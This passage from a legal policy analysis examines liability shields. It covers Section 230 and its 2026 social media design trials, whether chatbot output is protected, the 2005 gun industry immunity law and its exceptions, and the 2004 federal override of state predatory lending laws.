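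FOSTA's side effects were larger. Craigslist closed its personal ads in the United States within days of the final vote in Congress. *FOSTA in Legal Context* (2021), a law review study, concludes that the law's practical effects were far greater than its legal ones. Roll Call's *Advocates for sex workers vindicated in Section 230 debate* (2021) recounts earlier warnings from advocates that the law would endanger sex workers and chill lawful speech. GAO found that many operators moved their sites overseas after the seizure and the new law, making it harder for police to gather evidence against traffickers. The two events came too close together to separate their effects. Still, FOSTA gave victims little and led cautious companies to drop whole services, much as the judges in *Zeran* had feared.

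The TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025 takes a narrower approach. It criminalizes publishing intimate images of someone without their consent, including realistic AI fakes. Since May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. The Act does not change the text of Section 230 or let victims sue a platform that ignores their requests. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the deadline.

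*Zeran* removed the duty to act on a warning, and Congress has in effect restored it for this one kind of material. The incentive to delete too much has also returned, because the Act protects a platform that removes a lawful image in good faith but not one that wrongly leaves an image up, though an intimate image is at least easier to recognize than a false accusation of fraud.

### Suing over the design

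By allowing claims about how a product works, courts have narrowed Section 230's immunity more than Congress has. The Snapchat ruling, *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), concerned a 2017 crash in Wisconsin that killed three young men. Shortly before the crash, one of them had used the speed filter while the car was traveling at 123 miles per hour. Their parents argued that many users believed Snapchat would reward them for recording a speed above 100 miles per hour, and that Snap knew this.

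Daily Journal's *Major court cases over the past 30 years involving Section 230* explains why the claim survived. The parents blamed Snap for building a filter that encouraged reckless driving, not for anything a user had posted, and Snap could have removed the filter without reviewing any messages.

*Anderson v. TikTok* (2024) went further. A ten-year-old girl died after copying a TikTok video of the "blackout challenge", in which people choke themselves until they faint. Her mother could not use the *Lemmon* argument so easily, because the danger came from what the video showed. But TikTok's algorithm had recommended the video to the girl, and the appeals court held that such recommendations were TikTok's own expression rather than information provided by someone else. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, TikTok objected that publishers choose what to show and that courts had long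 protected those choices.

Other appeals courts agree with TikTok on this point. One ruled in 2025 that Section 230 protected Facebook from a claim that its algorithm had helped radicalize the man who murdered nine people at a church in Charleston. According to the legal blog internetcases, another court in April 2026 rejected a suit by two Rohingya plaintiffs, members of a persecuted minority in Myanmar, who said Facebook's design had amplified hatred against them. The reasoning in *Anderson* can also hurt plaintiffs, because if a recommendation is the platform's own speech, the platform can argue that the First Amendment protects it.

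Similar disputes have arisen over fraudulent ads. The law firm Finnegan describes recent cases in which claims against Meta survived because the plaintiffs said it had helped create the ads, while a claim that Meta had only supplied the tools for spreading them failed. The results depend heavily on how lawyers word the complaint, and after thirty years companies still cannot be sure which features Section 230 protects.

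### The 2026 trials

The design argument reached a jury in Los Angeles in early 2026. A 20-year-old woman, whom the court identified as Kaley or K.G.M., testified that she had become addicted to social media as a child and that it had worsened her mental health. Her lawyers focused on features such as autoplay, which starts the next video automatically. TikTok and Snap settled before the trial. On March 25 the jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube was a substantial factor in harming her. It awarded $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026).

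The day before, a New Mexico jury had found against Meta in a separate case about children's safety. Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026) quotes a campaigner who saw the two verdicts as the end of the industry's "free rein".

In June the Los Angeles judge refused to order a new trial, and both companies appealed in July. Meta mainly argues, according to Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*, that Kaley was addicted to other people's content and not to the platforms themselves. The argument has some merit, since nobody would scroll for hours through an empty feed. But the same videos might do less harm if the app stopped after each one and asked whether to continue. A company could make that change without removing any post, just as Snap could have changed the filter in *Lemmon*.

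Thousands of similar cases depend on the answer. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who oversees the federal cases, refused to give the companies blanket immunity for design features (Chambers, *Product Liability and Safety*, 2026). In August 2026, an appeals court rejected the companies' Section 230 defense and let more than 3,000 suits proceed (Mion, *Meta, other companies must face thousands of lawsuits*, 2026). If each of 3,000 plaintiffs received the $6 million that the jury awarded Kaley, the total would be $18 billion, but many will receive nothing because each must prove that the design caused the injury.

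States have sued too. Massachusetts accused Meta of breaking the state's consumer protection law by designing Instagram to addict children, and its highest court allowed the case to continue in *Commonwealth v. Meta* in April. In August, Meta asked the U.S. Supreme Court to review a similar ruling from Nevada, according to MediaPost's *Meta To SCOTUS* (2026). A Supreme Court decision could settle how far the design argument extends, or reject it entirely.

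Meta settled the largest group of state claims on August 26, during a federal trial of 29 states' cases. PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026) reports that Meta agreed to pay about $17 billion and add child-safety measures to Facebook and Instagram, which resolved the claims of 47 states. Meta settled before its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was due to testify (Bangor Daily News, *Meta reaches $17B settlement with states in landmark trial*, 2026). The settlement avoided a verdict against Meta and left the legal question open for other companies.

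The largest award so far came from a different kind of claim. In October a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion after a jury found it had deceived users about privacy and content moderation on Facebook, according to Scripps News' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* (2026). Section 230 is a weak defense against a deception claim because the false statements are the company's own.

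These sums suggest how much the shield had been worth to Meta. They will probably also lead platforms to spend more on safer design, especially since Meta, unlike a judgment-proof firm, can pay. It is too early to know whether children will be better off.

### Bills to repeal or narrow the law

Both parties have turned against Section 230. Many Republicans think it lets platforms censor conservatives, while many Democrats think it lets them ignore abuse. Zaher counted more than 26 attempts to change or repeal it in the 2019–2020 Congress alone. In December 2025, Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Lindsey Graham, a Republican, introduced a bill that would repeal Section 230 two years after the bill became law, so that platforms would have a reason to negotiate a replacement. Congress has not passed the bill.

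Bills on children's safety have advanced further. Law360 reported in *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* that a Senate committee approved four in August 2026, covering addictive design and AI chatbots, but that they conflict with a House package several senators called "toothless". In November, Mollenkamp (2026) reported in *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* that senators still hoped to attach online safety measures to the annual defense bill.

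Full repeal would also remove the protection for moderation. Plaintiffs would still have to prove a tort, and the First Amendment would still apply, so platforms would not be liable for everything users post. But courts would have to work out the rules on liability for users' posts that *Zeran* stopped them from developing in 1997, and small sites would face years of expensive uncertainty in the meantime.

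### Text that an AI model writes

Most lawyers who have considered the question think that Section 230 does not cover what a chatbot writes, because the immunity applies to information that someone else provided and a chatbot composes its own answers. Cox, the law's co-author, said in 2023 that a company loses the protection if it contributed to creating the content, so for ChatGPT's output "Section 230 will not be a defense" (quoted in Reason's *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online*). Carson adds that the developer chooses the training data and fine-tunes the model. A website that only hosts AI text posted by its users would probably still have immunity for that text.

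The law professor Jess Miers took the contrary view in 2023, arguing that Section 230 should protect ChatGPT because a chatbot works more like a search engine, with answers that depend on the user's prompt and on text that other people wrote. She later told Reason that developers are at least partly the creators of what their models write. Another possibility is to treat the chatbot itself as the separate speaker, but the law professor Eugene Volokh objects that anyone it libeled would then have nobody to sue.

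The argument for immunity is stronger when the user is mostly responsible for the output, for example by deliberately bypassing reasonable safeguards to produce illegal content. Goldman has suggested that courts might treat the user and the model as co-creators, a status with no clear precedent. Reason therefore opposes a 2023 proposal by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal to exclude generative AI from Section 230 altogether, and would let courts decide case by case.

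Carson wants Congress to settle the matter before courts rule on the current lawsuits against chatbot makers. The wording of Section 230 seems to exclude a model's own output, but Zeran lost even though he also had a good argument from the wording.

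## Firearms: the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act of 2005

The Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act of 2005 protects gun makers and sellers from most lawsuits over crimes that other people commit with their products. Section 230 gives platforms similar protection for what their users do, and the White House AI framework would do the same for AI developers. Congress passed the gun law to stop a group of lawsuits by cities. The law required courts to dismiss the suits already under way and created no compensation fund.

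### The city lawsuits

In 1998 Chicago sued 22 gun manufacturers, 4 distributors and 12 gun shops. The city had effectively banned handguns since 1982, and it accused the industry of feeding an illegal market there through suburban shops. It called this a public nuisance, meaning conduct that endangers the health or safety of a whole community, and wanted the companies to pay part of the cost of police, fire and hospital services. New Orleans instead accused manufacturers of careless design for leaving out technology that would stop anyone but the owner from firing a gun, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act* (2025). Atlanta, Detroit and other cities also sued.

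The industry replied that the guns had worked as intended and that criminals had chosen to misuse them. Its trade association, the National Shooting Sports Foundation, still makes this argument. In June 2026 its spokesman told the Miami Herald that suing gun companies over crimes is like suing Anheuser-Busch and Ford over drunk driving. That comparison is a good reply to a claim that simply selling guns makes a company liable, but the cities also complained about the industry's own choices, such as supplying shops that sold to traffickers. The law allows similar suits over alcohol and cars. Most states let victims sue a bar that served an obviously drunk driver, and people hurt in a crash can sue a carmaker whose design made their injuries worse.

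Courts disagreed about these claims. The Ohio Supreme Court let Cincinnati's suit proceed in 2002, while the Illinois Supreme Court rejected Chicago's in 2004. In 2003 a federal judge in Brooklyn found after a trial that the industry had created a public nuisance, but dismissed the case because the plaintiff, the civil rights group NAACP, lacked standing, the legal right to bring it.

Supporters of a shield told Congress that a single successful suit could destroy the industry. Senator Jack Reed, an opponent, answered that only 57 of the 10 million tort suits filed from 1993 to 2003 had involved gun companies. Even a few suits could matter, because one award to a large city could exceed the value of a small gun maker. But no city had won damages at trial, and Reed and his allies pointed out that most gun companies were privately owned, so nobody could check what they spent on lawyers. Congress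 therefore had little of the evidence that Grey's test requires.

Congress also objected to the suits on principle. In the Act's findings, it called liability for harm "solely caused by others" an abuse of the legal system and warned that "a maverick judicial officer or petit jury" might expand liability in ways no legislature had approved. Senator Dianne Feinstein replied that companies are generally liable for their own negligence even when someone else is liable too.

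The bill's sponsor, Senator Larry Craig, insisted that it was "not a gun industry immunity bill". But the final law left out an amendment by Senator Carl Levin, included in earlier versions, that would have allowed suits over recklessness or gross negligence.

### What the Act bars and what it allows

The Act bars civil suits against licensed manufacturers and sellers, or trade associations, that result from someone's "criminal or unlawful misuse" of a gun, ammunition or a component part (U.S. Government Publishing Office, *Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms*, 2022). This includes suits by governments as well as individuals. It also includes requests for court orders, so a city cannot avoid the Act by asking a judge to change a company's practices instead of awarding damages.

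Congress wrote six exceptions:

- Victims can sue someone whom a court has already convicted of supplying a gun for use in a serious crime.
- They can sue a seller who supplied a gun to a person likely to misuse it, or whose violation of a safety law counts as negligence in itself.
- They can sue a manufacturer or seller that knowingly violated a law "applicable to the sale or marketing" of guns, if the violation was a proximate cause of the harm, meaning a sufficiently direct one.
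- Buyers can sue for breach of contract or warranty.
- People can sue over a defective gun, but not if someone fired it in a deliberate act that was a crime.
- The U.S. attorney general can enforce federal gun laws.

None of the exceptions gives anyone a new right to sue. A victim still needs a claim under some other law, as the gun-control group Everytown Law explains in *IV. Predicate Exception*. The Act's clause on children under 17 helps them little because their suits must still fit one of the first five exceptions.

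The gun law does nearly the opposite of the 1994 aircraft law, which let people on the ground keep their right to sue. A buyer whose rifle explodes can sue the manufacturer, but a bystander shot by a criminal usually cannot.

The third exception is the most important. Lawyers call it the predicate exception because the suit depends on an underlying, or predicate, violation of another law. Congress gave two examples: falsifying sales records, and helping to sell a gun to someone the company has reason to believe cannot legally own one. But it didn't say whether a law has to mention guns to be "applicable" to their sale, and most of the litigation since 2005 has been about what that word means.

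### Most early suits failed

New York City had sued the industry in 2000 under the state's criminal nuisance law, which covers any conduct that endangers many people. On the day the Act passed, the manufacturers asked the court to dismiss the case. The city argued that a law is applicable to gun sales if a court can apply it to them. The companies argued that the Act's exception covers only laws that expressly regulate guns.

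The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont, rejected both readings in 2008. It held that a predicate law must expressly regulate guns, have already been applied by courts to gun sales, or clearly involve buying and selling guns. The nuisance law met none of these criteria, so the city lost.

A year later, another appeals court rejected a suit over a 1999 attack in which a gunman wounded five people at a Jewish community center in Los Angeles and then killed a postal worker, Joseph Ileto. The plaintiffs relied on California's general negligence and nuisance statutes, but the court held in *Ileto v. Glock* (Graber 2009) that writing an old judge-made rule into a statute does not make it a law about selling guns.

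Plaintiffs did better when they could allege a violation of gun laws. In 2012 a New York court let a wounded student sue over a pistol that an Ohio dealer had sold to a trafficker in a single transaction with 86 others. The student alleged that the sellers had knowingly allowed purchases on behalf of people who could not buy guns themselves. In 2007 an Indiana court had let the city of Gary continue its suit, partly because Gary had also alleged illegal sales. These cases were exceptions, and Dale (2023) concludes that the Act has caused most victims' suits against manufacturers to fail.

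### *Soto* and the Sandy Hook settlement

In December 2012 a gunman used a Bushmaster rifle to kill 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. Some of the families sued Remington, which owned the Bushmaster brand, under Connecticut's Unfair Trade Practices Act. This consumer protection law bans unfair or deceptive business practices and does not mention guns. The families argued that Remington had advertised the rifle for "waging war and killing human beings", and that the advertisements had influenced the gunman, a young man who dreamed of joining the Army.

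The Connecticut Supreme Court allowed this claim in *Soto v. Bushmaster* (2019). It reasoned that states have traditionally used consumer protection laws, not gun-specific laws, to police dangerous advertising, and that Congress must have known this. Connecticut courts had already applied the state's consumer protection law to gun sales, so the ruling arguably fits the Second Circuit's test. The court added that Congress had wanted to protect companies from liability for harm caused *solely* by others, whereas the families alleged that Remington's own marketing had contributed to the harm.

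The families settled for $73 million in 2022, so no jury decided the hardest question, whether the advertisements had caused the attack. The gunman's mother had bought the rifle, and a jury might have doubted that he would have behaved differently without the marketing.

The settlement also did little to deter Remington. Its insurers paid, and the company had filed for bankruptcy in 2018 and again in 2020, after which other companies bought its businesses. Insurers may now charge more to other gun makers that advertise aggressively, but that incentive would be indirect and probably weak. The families also obtained thousands of pages of internal company documents that would have stayed secret if the case had been dismissed early, and they kept the right to publish them.

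### States write their own predicate laws

Levin and Lytton argue in *The Contours of Gun Industry Immunity* that the Act stops judges from expanding liability but leaves state legislatures free to do so. New York tested this idea in July 2021 with a nuisance law that applies only to the gun industry. The law bars companies from knowingly or recklessly endangering the public through how they make, sell or market guns, and requires them to use "reasonable controls and procedures" to prevent illegal possession of their products. Its sponsors openly designed it to fit the predicate exception. California, New Jersey, Illinois and several other states passed similar laws.

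The trade association and fourteen companies sued to block New York's law. They argued that Congress could not have meant to ban nuisance suits and then allow them again as soon as a state wrote nuisance into a gun statute. The objection is serious because the law's "reasonable controls" requirement is almost as vague as the negligence standard Congress had tried to keep from juries.

The Second Circuit upheld New York's law anyway in *National Shooting Sports Foundation, Inc. v. James* (2025). The law expressly regulates guns, which was enough under the 2008 ruling, and the judges considered New York's motives irrelevant. Judge Dennis Jacobs agreed only reluctantly because he thought the state had set out to defeat the federal law.

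The ruling is narrow because the companies challenged New York's law before anyone had used it against them, and therefore had to show that every possible use of it would be invalid. They could not, because the federal Act plainly allows some suits under that law, such as one against a company that knowingly skips background checks and arms a killer. The court did not decide whether a suit can proceed if the plaintiff proves only recklessness, which violates New York's law but is not the knowing violation that the federal Act's exception requires.

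In *Brief for U.S. Senator Ted Cruz, U.S. Representative Russell Fry* (Cruz and Fry 2026), Cruz, Fry and 75 other members of Congress urged the Supreme Court to take the case. The Court refused on June 15, 2026 (*National Shooting Sports Foundation, Inc., et al., Petitioners v. Letitia James* 2026). The refusal left the law in force and gave other states a model, though it did not mean the Court endorsed the law.

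Chicago is suing Glock under Illinois's version of the law because criminals can turn Glock's pistols into machine guns with a cheap device. The City of Chicago (2025) cited the New York ruling to the court within a day. That October, Glock announced that it would discontinue many of its pistols and sell a redesigned line. The lawsuits may have influenced this decision, but California had also just banned the sale of easily converted pistols.

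### Mexico's case

Mexico sued seven American gun manufacturers and a distributor in 2021. The Mexican government estimates that traffickers smuggle 200,000 guns a year from the United States. American investigators traced guns that Mexico recovered from 2019 to 2024 and found that about two-thirds had come from the United States. Mexico argued that the companies knew their guns were reaching drug cartels, and that they designed and marketed some models to appeal to cartel members. It claimed that they had aided and abetted illegal sales, which would be a predicate violation.

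In *Smith & Wesson Brands v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously ruled for the gun manufacturers. Mexico had not identified particular illegal sales that they helped to make. The Court reasoned that knowing some dealers break the law, and failing to stop them, does not amount to taking part in their crimes. It noted that models popular with cartels may also appeal to law-abiding buyers.

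This decision makes it hard to sue a manufacturer for helping unidentified dealers commit crimes. It does not bar suits under New York's law, because that law makes the lack of reasonable controls a violation in itself, so a plaintiff need not prove that the company took part in anyone else's crime. The Court also did not decide which state laws are "applicable" to gun sales.

### The rulings of 2026

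In April 2022 a man fired about 239 shots at the Edmund Burke School in Washington, D.C., from an apartment across the street. He badly wounded Karen Lowy, who was waiting to pick up her daughter, and Antonio Harris, a security guard. They sued more than a dozen makers of guns, ammunition and accessories, mainly under Virginia's false advertising and consumer protection laws. They accuse the companies of marketing military-style products to impulsive young men.

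A federal judge dismissed both suits in 2024. He held that the plaintiffs lacked standing because they could not trace their injuries to the companies, and that the 2005 Act barred the claims in any case. In February 2026 an appeals court voted two to one to reverse the ruling on standing. The majority in *Lowy v. Daniel Defense, LLC* (King 2026) also threw out the judge's ruling on the Act, reasoning that a judge who thinks a court has no power to hear a case should not go on to decide it.

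The companies asked the Supreme Court to step in. The plaintiffs do not claim the gunman ever saw the advertisements, according to *SCOTUS Signals Interest in Case Holding Gunmaker Financially Responsible for Shooting* (Edwards 2026), an article on a gun-rights site. This makes their case weaker than *Soto*, in which the families alleged that the marketing had influenced the gunman's choice of rifle. *Supreme Court Punts on Gun Industry's Latest Legal Fight* (Edwards 2026) reports that the Court declined in December to halt the suits. The lower courts still have to decide whether the Act bars them.

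Another dispute concerns which products the Act covers. In October 2026, a judge held that it does not protect magazines, the containers that feed ammunition into a gun, according to *Judge Rules Magazines Not Covered Under PLCAA* (Knighton 2026). The Act covers a gun's "component part", and it is debatable whether a detachable magazine qualifies. If other courts agree, several of the companies that Lowy and Harris sued could lose immunity for some of their products.

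Congress itself has not added any exceptions. Members have introduced bills to repeal all or part of the Act in every Congress since 2013, but none has become law.

### A product with no safety regulator

The aircraft and vaccine laws at least left a federal agency in charge of safety, but no agency has that role for guns. The Consumer Product Safety Act of 1972 excludes them, so the Consumer Product Safety Commission can order a recall of a toy gun but not a real one. The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives licenses dealers and inspects their records, but it does not test American-made guns for safety. Imported handguns must meet certain federal standards. In 2005 Senator Barbara Boxer proposed applying equivalent standards to domestic handguns, but Congress did not adopt the proposal.

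This gap matters most for accidents that a different design might have prevented. In 2001 a 13-year-old boy in Illinois found his father's Beretta pistol, removed the magazine and pulled the trigger, believing the gun was empty. A round was still in the chamber, and it killed his friend Joshua Adames. The Illinois Supreme Court ruled in 2009 that the Act barred the family's claims against Beretta. The exception for defective guns did not apply because the boy had pulled the trigger deliberately and a juvenile court had found that he committed an offense.

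Suppose a device that shows whether a pistol is loaded would add $5 to the cost of each of a million pistols and prevent ten shootings that would each do $1 million of harm. The device would cost $5 million and prevent $10 million of harm, so it is worth having. But if firing the pistol was a crime in six of the ten shootings, the manufacturer could owe damages for only the other four, or $4 million, and would save money by leaving the device out.

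### What lawsuits had changed before 2005

*Availability of Litigation as a Public Health Tool for Firearm Injury Prevention* (Vernick, Rutkow and Salmon 2007) uses legal and historical case studies to compare guns with vaccines and motor vehicles. It examines how lawsuits had affected each product's safety and how the law limited those suits.

Cars offer the best evidence that lawsuits can make a product safer. In February 1978 a California jury awarded a badly burned teenager more than $125 million because Ford had built the Pinto with a fuel tank that could explode in a rear-end crash. The judge greatly reduced the award, but that June Ford recalled 1.5 million cars to fix the tanks. Federal regulators were also pressing Ford, so the verdict was not the only cause of the recall. Lawsuits over the whooping cough vaccine had more mixed results.

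Gun lawsuits had achieved less. In 2000 Smith & Wesson agreed with the Clinton administration and several cities to include locks with its guns, develop guns that only the owner could fire, and hold its dealers to stricter rules. Gun owners boycotted the company, its British parent sold it the next year, and most of the agreement never took effect. In 2004 Bushmaster and a Washington State gun shop paid $2.5 million to victims of the 2002 Washington, D.C., sniper attacks. The rifle used in the attacks had disappeared from the shop. Bushmaster also promised to teach its dealers safer practices.

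The comparison of the three industries shows what lawsuits can do, but not how many gun injuries the 2005 Act caused. Cars and vaccines, unlike guns, had federal safety regulators. Most gun deaths are suicides or deliberate killings, and safer design prevents these less reliably than it prevents fuel fires in cars. The study also appeared too early to use data on the Act's effects.

### Evidence since 2005

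The best later evidence concerns dealers. Before Chicago sued in 1998, undercover police officers had caught twelve suburban shops making apparently illegal sales. Webster and colleagues (2006) found that the flow of new guns to criminals in Chicago fell 46% after the stings and the lawsuit, but did not change significantly in Gary, where the authorities had taken similar action. The study cannot separate the effect of the lawsuit from that of the stings and the publicity.

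In 2006 and 2007, after the Act passed, New York City brought similar suits against 27 out-of-state dealers whose employees had sold guns to investigators posing as illegal buyers. The suits could proceed because they alleged knowing violations of gun-sale laws. Most of the dealers agreed to let a court-appointed monitor supervise their sales. Webster and Vernick (2013) studied ten of these dealers and found that their guns became over 80% less likely to turn up in New York crimes. Total crime probably fell by less, because some traffickers may have moved to other shops. The result suggests that the predicate exception preserved a useful kind of lawsuit against dealers who break the law, but the effect of lawsuits over manufacturers' design choices was not tested in a comparable way.

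Some evidence suggests that the Act helped the industry. The Congressional Research Service cites a 2024 study by the economist Mark Gius, which found that the Act increased handgun production and sales but had little effect on rifles and shotguns. That pattern could also reflect the spread of concealed-carry laws, which increased demand for handguns in particular. American manufacturers made about 3.2 million guns in 2005 and 11.5 million in 2016, but the industry had not been shrinking much before the Act, unlike the aircraft industry before 1994.

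There seems to be no good causal estimate of the Act's effect on gun deaths or safety features. Gun deaths rose from about 30,700 in 2005 to 48,800 in 2021, but the death rate was almost flat for the first nine years, which does not suggest a sudden effect. The liability shield's effect is hard to isolate because it applied everywhere at once and the same law required licensed sellers to provide a lock or storage device with almost every handgun. More than thirty states had already restricted lawsuits against the industry, so researchers could compare dealers there with dealers in states where the federal shield was new. But they would need detailed records of where crime guns were sold, and Congress has sharply limited access to these since 2003.

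## Mortgage lending: the 2004 override of state predatory lending laws

In January 2004 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the Treasury agency that charters and supervises national banks, exempted those banks from most state laws on mortgage lending. Congress never voted on this exemption, although it did vote on the gun law the following year. Like the failed 2025 moratorium on state AI laws, the exemption targeted state regulation rather than lawsuits. The OCC's own standards against abusive loans were much less specific than the state rules they replaced. Because only some lenders were exempt and only some states had strict laws, researchers could study the exemption's effects by comparing lenders and states.

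### What the states had banned

Subprime mortgages, which carry higher interest rates because the borrowers have weak credit, became common in the 1990s. Some lenders made their money by persuading homeowners to refinance repeatedly and charging large fees each time. In 1999 North Carolina passed the first broad state law against such practices. It banned refinancing that gave the borrower no reasonable benefit. It also banned prepayment penalties (fees for paying off a loan early) on mortgages of up to $150,000. If the fees on a loan exceeded 5% of the amount borrowed, the lender could not add them to the debt and had to check that the borrower could afford the payments.

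Lenders warned that the law would cut off credit to poorer borrowers. Subprime lending in the state did fall, but Quercia, Stegman and Davis (2003) found that most of the decline was in refinancings with the features the law was meant to stop. About thirty states had laws against predatory lending by the end of 2007 (White, Reid and colleagues, *The Impact of State Anti-Predatory Lending Laws on the Foreclosure Crisis*).

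Georgia's 2002 law caused more trouble. Lenders usually sell their mortgages to investors, who pool them and issue bonds. The law let borrowers sue whoever held certain loans for the original lender's violations, with no cap on damages. In January 2003 the rating agency Standard & Poor's announced that it would not rate bonds backed by Georgia mortgages because it could not estimate the possible losses. Investors stopped buying many of the loans, and some lenders stopped making them. The legislature limited investors' liability that March.

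### The OCC's rule and its reasons

The Civil War-era National Bank Act gives national banks their powers. The OCC concluded that state laws that would "obstruct, impair, or condition" those powers did not apply to national banks. OCC's *Bank Activities and Operations; Real Estate Lending and Appraisals* (2004) lists the kinds of state law that did not apply, including those on licenses, loan terms, disclosures, escrow accounts and interest rates. State laws on contracts, torts and crime still applied if they affected lending only incidentally, so a borrower could sue a national bank for fraud.

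The exemption also covered operating subsidiaries, the separate companies through which many national banks made mortgages. The Congressional Research Service also describes a companion rule under which only the OCC could supervise national banks, except where federal law provided otherwise.

The OCC argued that lending had become a national business and that forty million Americans moved every year. It said banks facing different rules in each state would have to absorb the cost, pass it on to customers or stop offering some loans. It cited Georgia as evidence that banks would stop offering loans, although Georgia had already amended the part of its law that had alarmed investors most.

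The OCC had little evidence of what it cost banks to comply with state predatory lending laws. Six banks reported spending $44 million to start complying with a California law, but that law required a warning about making only minimum payments. Another bank expected to pay $7.1 million for annual statements to credit card customers. The only figure for predatory lending laws was 250 days of programming, about a year's work for one programmer, to update one of several computer systems for the laws of three states and the District of Columbia. The full cost was certainly higher, but the OCC did not try to estimate it or compare it with what borrowers would lose, as Grey's test would require.

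In place of the state laws, the OCC barred national banks from making consumer loans based mainly on what they could recover by seizing the borrower's property, without considering whether the borrower could repay. It also barred unfair or deceptive practices, but it had no authority to specify by rule which practices were unfair.

Suppose a lender persuades someone with a $100,000 mortgage to refinance for no real benefit and adds $6,000 in fees to the debt. North Carolina banned such loans outright. The OCC's first standard allowed the loan if the borrower could afford the payments. The OCC could still punish the bank, but only if it investigated and showed that this particular loan was unfair or deceptive.

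### The states' objections

The OCC received about 2,600 comments. Most of the opposition came from real estate agents, who feared that banks would enter their business. All fifty state attorneys general also commented. State officials argued that the OCC lacked the authority for such a broad rule and doubted that it could protect consumers on its own. In *Barnett Bank v. Nelson* (1996), the Supreme Court had held that states may regulate national banks if their rules do not "prevent or significantly interfere" with the banks' powers. The OCC's rule overrode state laws that put conditions on those powers. The OCC said this wording meant the same thing as the Court's, but almost any regulation puts some condition on what a bank may do.

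The agency replied that it was already a tough regulator. In 2000 it had made Providian, a bank, pay customers more than $300 million. But its most recent case over abusive home loans, in November 2003, had won just over $100,000 for about thirty borrowers. Comptroller John D. Hawke Jr. said there was "scant evidence" of predatory lending by regulated banks (OCC, 2004). That could equally have been a reason to keep the state laws, since honest banks would have had to change little about their loans to comply.

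The OCC also had a financial interest in the outcome, because it is funded by fees from the banks it supervises, and banks can choose between a state and a federal charter. JPMorgan Chase and HSBC moved their main American banks to federal charters in 2004. They had other business reasons, but an exemption from state law made the federal charter more attractive.

### *Watters* and the limits of state supervision

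A dispute in Michigan tested whether the exemption covered a national bank's subsidiaries. Wachovia Mortgage, a North Carolina company, had registered with Michigan as a mortgage lender. After it became an operating subsidiary of Wachovia Bank in 2003, it gave up its registration and argued that Michigan could no longer inspect its books or investigate complaints against it. The bank sued Linda Watters, the state's commissioner of financial services, who replied that the subsidiary was an ordinary state-chartered company and not a national bank.

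In April 2007, when subprime lenders were already failing, the Supreme Court ruled 5 to 3 for the bank in *Watters v. Wachovia Bank*. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote for the majority that mortgage lending was part of the bank's federal powers whether it lent through a department or a subsidiary. Justice John Paul Stevens dissented, arguing that Congress had never exempted such subsidiaries from state law.

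The states regained some power in 2009, when the Court held in *Cuomo v. Clearing House Association* that a state attorney general could sue a national bank to enforce any state law that federal law did not preempt. The decision struck down part of the companion rule, but the predatory lending laws remained preempted.

### What changed when the state laws stopped applying

*Partial deregulation and competition* (Di Maggio, Kermani and Korgaonkar, 2019) compares national banks in states with predatory lending laws to national banks in states without them, where the January 2004 rule changed little. Lenders everywhere took more risks during the housing boom, so simply comparing loans before and after the rule would be misleading. A boom that affected all national banks alike would not create a difference between the two groups.

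National banks in states with predatory lending laws increased their use of prepayment penalties relative to national banks in other states. These penalties are especially harmful to subprime borrowers, who may need to refinance when a low introductory rate ends. An earlier draft, *Deregulation, Competition and the Race to the Bottom* (Di Maggio, Kermani and Korgaonkar, 2015), also compared national banks with lenders that the OCC did not regulate. It found increases in both prepayment penalties and negative amortization, in which the monthly payment is less than the interest, so the debt grows.

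In counties where national banks had a larger share of the market, competitors that still had to obey state law also began to offer more loans with risky features those laws did not restrict, such as delayed repayment of the principal. They attracted borrowers with low introductory rates. Comparing exempt and non-exempt lenders therefore understates the effect of the rule, because it also led non-exempt lenders to take more risk.

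The Center for Responsible Lending's *Allowing National Banks to Ignore State Lending Laws Encouraged Risky Lending* reports that national banks' share of subprime lending rose from 9% to 20% between 2004 and 2007 in the states that had held them to stricter laws. The center campaigns against predatory lending, and its figures do not adjust for other differences between states, but they are consistent with the more careful studies.

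### Whether more of the loans defaulted

*The Impact of Federal Preemption of State Antipredatory Lending Laws* (Ding, Quercia and colleagues, 2012) also used differences among states and lenders, but looked at defaults. An earlier version, *Preemption Effect* (2010), found that in states with predatory lending laws, loans that OCC-regulated lenders made after the rule were more likely to default than loans they had made before it. That comparison alone is weak evidence that the rule caused the increase, because borrowers who bought near the peak of the market were more likely to default whoever the lender was.

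The comparison with independent mortgage companies, which still had to follow the state laws, is more informative. Default risk on refinancings, which the state laws regulated most heavily, often rose more at OCC-regulated lenders than at the independent companies. But the pattern was not uniform, and some lenders may have moved into riskier markets for reasons unrelated to the rule.

Di Maggio and Kermani (2015), in *Credit-Induced Boom and Bust*, compared counties where national banks had a large market share with counties where they had a small one, and estimated that the exemption increased annual lending by about 11%. The OCC had correctly predicted that uniform rules would make credit more available. But house prices and local employment rose with the lending and then fell sharply. Delinquencies were lower during the boom, when borrowers in trouble could refinance or sell at a profit,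 and higher in the bust.

A study that ended in 2006 would therefore have found more credit and fewer missed payments, and might have judged the rule a success.

### How much of the crisis the rule explains

Defenders of the OCC point out that many of the worst loans came from lenders the rule did not cover. The attorneys general had acknowledged in 2003 that most mortgage complaints and state enforcement actions did not involve banks. They added that most major subprime lenders belonged to the same corporate groups as banks. But those lenders were usually not subsidiaries of the banks, so the exemption did not cover them. New Century and Ameriquest, two of the largest subprime lenders, were independent companies that the states could regulate throughout the boom. In 2006, after years of abusive lending, Ameriquest agreed to pay $325 million to settle claims by 49 states.

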